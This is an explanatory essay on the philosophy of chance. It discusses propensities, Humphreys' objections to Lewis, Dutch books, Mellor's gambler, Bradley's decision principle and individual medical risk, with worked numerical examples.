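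Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2017), in *The Double Life of Probability*, finds it controversial to define chance as a kind of idealised credence, and reaches Lewis's conclusion another way. On this account, a quantity counts as chance only if it can serve as an expert whose numbers people should adopt. An expert must at least be accurate in the weak sense that no rival set of numbers is closer to the truth in every possible outcome. Suppose a candidate gives the photon a chance of 0.4 of passing through the mirror and 0.7 of not passing through. Its Brier penalty is 0.85 if the photon passes through and 0.25 if it doesn't. A rival that gives 0.35 and 0.65 has penalties of 0.845 and 0.245, which are lower in both cases. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proves that a candidate can't be beaten in this way exactly when it is additive and gives certainties the value 1.

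This is a good reason not to base our degrees of belief on a non-additive tendency, but not a reason to think that no such tendencies exist. Additivity also doesn't determine how the propensity for one event given another relates to the unconditional propensities.

Humphreys objects to the direction of Lewis's inference. Propensities are objective features of the world, and he is not attracted to the idea that personal probabilities must constrain them. He accepts that the world should influence belief, since ignoring it can be "financially ruinous" for a gambler. His complaint about the co-production reading also applies to Lewis, who defines a conditional chance as the same kind of ratio. A ratio suits belief, but it loses the causal direction that Humphreys considers essential to a conditional propensity.

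Lewis's theory does give chances a direction in time. He showed that later chances come from earlier ones by conditionalising on everything that has happened in between. The ratio of 2/3 for a photon that does not pass through never becomes a later chance, because the full history includes whether the photon reached the mirror as well as the fact that it did not pass through.

### Betting on the mirror

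Unconditional propensities for whole courses of events are good guides to belief. If someone prices a €1 ticket on each of the photon's four possible courses of events at its propensity, and adds these prices to get the prices of all her other tickets, no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against her. Her credence that the photon reached the mirror, given that it passes through, is then 0.4/0.4 = 1. This value follows from the coherence of her beliefs, whether or not the set-up has a matching propensity.

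Gandolfi's bookmaker used ordinary tickets to exploit someone who bet by CI, but a conditional ticket shows her mistake more directly. Suppose she prices a conditional ticket on "reaches the mirror, given that it passes through" at 80 cents, and still prices a €1 ticket on the photon's passing through at 40 cents. The bookmaker buys the conditional ticket from her and sells her, for 4 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if the photon passes through. The table gives her gains and losses in cents.

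| Result | Conditional ticket, sold for 80 | 10-cent ticket, bought for 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photon passes through | −20 | +6 | −14 |
| Photon does not pass through | 0 | −4 | −4 |

A photon that passes through must have reached the mirror, so she pays out €1 on a ticket she sold for 80 cents. If the photon doesn't pass through, she refunds the 80 cents and loses the price of the other ticket. Someone who set her prices using zero influence would do even worse, because she would give the conditional ticket away and lose €1 whenever a photon passed through.

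She mistakenly uses a measure of influence as a measure of evidence. The 0.8 measures the source's tendency, but the ticket pays according to how many of the photons that pass through have reached the mirror, and all of them have. Humphreys warned against confusing the two measures, so her losses do not refute CI. But they show that conditional propensities, read causally, cannot guide conditional credences as Lewis's argument requires, so the argument cannot show that these propensities obey the probability calculus.

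A price of 0.8 would be right if the condition were a detector click that a technician causes with an electrical pulse, because such a click is no evidence about the photon.

### Mellor's gambler

Mellor (1971), in *The Matter of Chance*, also approached chance through belief, defining an event's chance by the degree of belief that embodies knowledge of that chance. If a coin has a chance of 1/2 of landing heads, something about the toss warrants a partial belief of exactly 1/2 in heads. As in Lewis's argument, chances that equal coherent partial beliefs obey the probability calculus. But Mellor's propensities have no degrees, so this conclusion applies to the chances that display a propensity, not to the propensity itself.

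Mellor needed a reason why only one degree of belief is warranted. He imagined a gambler who must bet many times on the same kind of event. As with Anna's bets, she names the odds before her opponent chooses the stakes and which side to take. By the law of large numbers, the frequency of wins will very probably be close to the chance. Mellor argued that if her odds match the chance, she can therefore know that she will break even.

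Salmon agreed that the chances warrant matching beliefs and thought Ramsey had argued for this persuasively, but he found Mellor's argument unconvincing. Mellor used "breaking even" to mean only that the average loss per bet is small. Salmon described a man who bets one mark on each of 100,000 tosses at even odds, wins 49,500 times and loses 50,500 times. His average loss is only one pfennig per bet, so he has roughly broken even in Mellor's sense, but he has lost 1,000 marks.

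A loss that large would be unlucky with a fair coin. The typical gain or loss after 100,000 tosses is about 316 marks. But after ten million tosses it is about 3,160 marks, even though the average per toss has fallen to 0.03 pfennigs. So Salmon is right that a shrinking average does not protect against growing losses.

He also pointed out that the law of large numbers applies only to independent trials, and that it is stated in terms of probability, which is what Mellor wanted to explain. For Mellor, the law means that a strong belief about the frequency is warranted, but this belief needs a warrant as much as the belief about a single toss does.

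Part of the argument still holds. Suppose the coin is fair but the gambler prices heads at 0.51, and her opponent makes her buy at that price on every toss, with a total stake of two marks per toss. Her expected loss is 2 pfennigs a toss, or 2,000 marks over 100,000 tosses and 200,000 marks over ten million. She would lose money much more slowly at odds that matched the chance. This will persuade anyone who already lets chances guide her expectations, but it cannot explain why she should.

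Philosophers are still looking for such an explanation. In *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle*, Barrett and Chen (2025) derive Lewis's rule from exchangeable credences and a mathematical definition of a random sequence, and say the derivation is not circular. Even if it succeeds, it gives no independent reason to think that physical tendencies obey the probability calculus, because the exchangeable credences it starts from already do.

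Mellor took chances to be physical facts that warrant beliefs, whereas *Conditional Chance and Warranted Credence* identifies them with the warranted beliefs themselves, meaning the credences of a perfect reasoner who knows all the relevant facts about the past and present. One advantage is that such a reasoner can have a credence that it rained yesterday given that the lawn is wet, while a propensity theory gives no value for this non-causal conditional chance. But a reasoner who knows the whole past already knows whether it rained, so to get a value between 0 and 1 we have to use her credences from before the rain was due. The paper also openly rules out "by fiat" the possibility that chances break the laws of probability, so it cannot be used against Humphreys on that point.

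### Chances and choices

People use chances to make choices as well as to form beliefs. Bradley (2025), in *Chance as a guide to life*, argues that the core of the concept of chance is a principle about choice. If two actions have the same two possible outcomes, one better than the other, and someone knows the chance of each outcome given each action, she should choose the action that gives the better outcome the higher chance. For example, one $5 bet pays $10 if more than 5 millimetres of rain fall next month, and another pays $10 otherwise. If the chance of that much rain is greater than 0.5, she should take the first bet.

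Bradley shows that, given weak assumptions about rational preference, this principle implies a version of the Principal Principle but does not follow from it. This principle also implies stochastic dominance, a rule that covers actions with more than two outcomes. The rule favours one action over another if, for any given outcome, it gives a higher chance of doing at least as well as that outcome.

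*Chance as a Guide to Life* uses a vaccine as one of its examples. A disease will infect 80 per cent of a population and kill 10 per cent of those infected. The vaccine prevents infection but has a 15 per cent risk of side-effects that are worse than surviving the disease. The paper says that stochastic dominance favours vaccination, but its figures do not support this. Without the vaccine, a person has a 92 per cent chance of an outcome at least as good as surviving the disease. With it, the chance is only 85 per cent. Vaccination may still be the right choice, because it removes an 8 per cent chance of death, but to show this we must weigh how bad death is against how bad the side-effects are.

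Bradley's principle requires only part of the probability calculus. The chances of the good and bad outcomes of each action have to add up to 1, because otherwise one action could make both outcomes more likely than another action would, and it would be unclear which to choose. Weighing the vaccine's risks also requires additivity. But the principle never uses the chance of an action given its outcome, so a separate probability function for each action would be enough, as in the indexed account, and Bayes' theorem would not have to yield chances of actions given outcomes. The paper assumes from the start that chances are probabilities and that conditional chances are conditional probabilities, but it adopts this as a convenient framework, without having shown that choice requires it.

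According to an abstract published by the London School of Economics, Bradley holds that the chance of an outcome given an action measures how effectively the action brings it about. This is close to Humphreys' causal reading, and a ratio of probabilities can fail to measure it. In an example by Robert Nozick, a woman may have inherited a fatal disease from her father, and people with the disease tend to choose academic careers. Her becoming an academic would be evidence of the disease but would not cause it.

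Before her conception, the ratio may well make the disease more probable given an academic career. But by the time she chooses a career, she either has the disease or does not, so on Lewis's view its chance is already 1 or 0, whatever she chooses. CI and the ratio definition then agree, because they can conflict only over an earlier event whose chance is still between 0 and 1. So if she goes by the chances at the time of her decision, she will not reject an academic career to avoid a disease she may already have.

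### One patient's risk

Suppose a doctor tells a patient that he has a 3 per cent risk of a heart attack in the next ten years. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, uses Humphreys and Suárez's distinctions to separate three possible meanings of this claim. The first is a frequency, the share of a group of people like him who had heart attacks within ten years. The second is a propensity, which depends on his own arteries, habits and circumstances. The third is the doctor's credence. The frequency could be 3 per cent even if every member of the group had a propensity of 0 or 1.

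People easily mistake a proportion of a group for an individual's risk. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87 per cent, and added that the risk is different for each woman. Dawid (2018), in *On Individual Risk*, suggests that the number came from a genetics company's website, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by the age of 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. Dawid asks whether Jolie was right to take this group proportion as her own risk.

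In a hypothetical study of 1,000 men, 100 have narrowed arteries and each of these has a propensity of 0.21 to have a heart attack within ten years. The other 900 each have a propensity of 0.01. If the results match these propensities, 21 + 9 = 30 men have heart attacks, or 3 per cent. Before seeing any test result, a doctor who knows all this, but nothing that distinguishes her patient from the men in the study, should have a credence of 0.03 that he will have a heart attack within ten years.

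She orders a scan that is positive for 90 per cent of men with narrowed arteries and 10 per cent of the others. Among 1,000 men like her patient, it would be positive for 90 with narrowed arteries and 90 without. If her patient's scan is positive, her credence that his arteries are narrowed should therefore rise from 0.1 to 0.5, by Bayes' theorem. Her credence in a heart attack becomes 0.5 × 0.21 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.11. If she then prescribes a drug that halves the propensity for a heart attack in both kinds of patient, her credence should fall to 0.055.

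| | Before the scan | After a positive scan | After he starts the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency in the study | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Patient's propensity | 21% or 1% | 21% or 1% | 10.5% or 0.5% |
| Doctor's credence | 3% | 11% | 5.5% |

The scan changes only the doctor's credence, just as tosses of Laplace's coin changed beliefs about its bias without changing the coin. The drug changes the patient's propensity, and the doctor's credence changes because she knows what the drug does.

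Dawid uses exchangeability to justify her first step, from the frequency in the study to a credence about one man. It requires only that she have no information that would lead her to treat one patient differently from another, not that she believe they are all alike. Once she learns something relevant about her patient, the overall frequency is no longer the right credence for him.

Extra information can also place a case in more than one group. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, about to take a statistics examination. We could estimate his risk of failing from how often he fails other examinations or from how often other students fail this one. Both frequencies are relevant, but they will usually differ, and neither uses all the evidence. A doctor has the same difficulty with a patient who smokes and trains as an athlete.

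Devanesan is replying to Jonathan Fuller, who proposed that we treat individual risks as credences. Devanesan answers that this does not tell the doctor which credence to have. If the doctor knows what each of two drugs does alone but not how they interact, Devanesan thinks there is no rational credence for a patient who takes both. That seems too strict, because the doctor can divide her credence among the possible interactions, as she would among the possible biases of a coin. But Devanesan is right that calling the number a credence does not supply the missing evidence, and that the doctor needs a model of what causes heart attacks to estimate her patient's propensity to have one.

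Dawid doubts that there is one true individual risk to estimate. He works out what individual risks imply about frequencies in groups, and finds that the risks are essentially unique only relative to a specified body of information and that usually nobody can compute them. On that view, the patient's risk is 3 per cent relative to the study and 11 per cent relative to the study and the scan.
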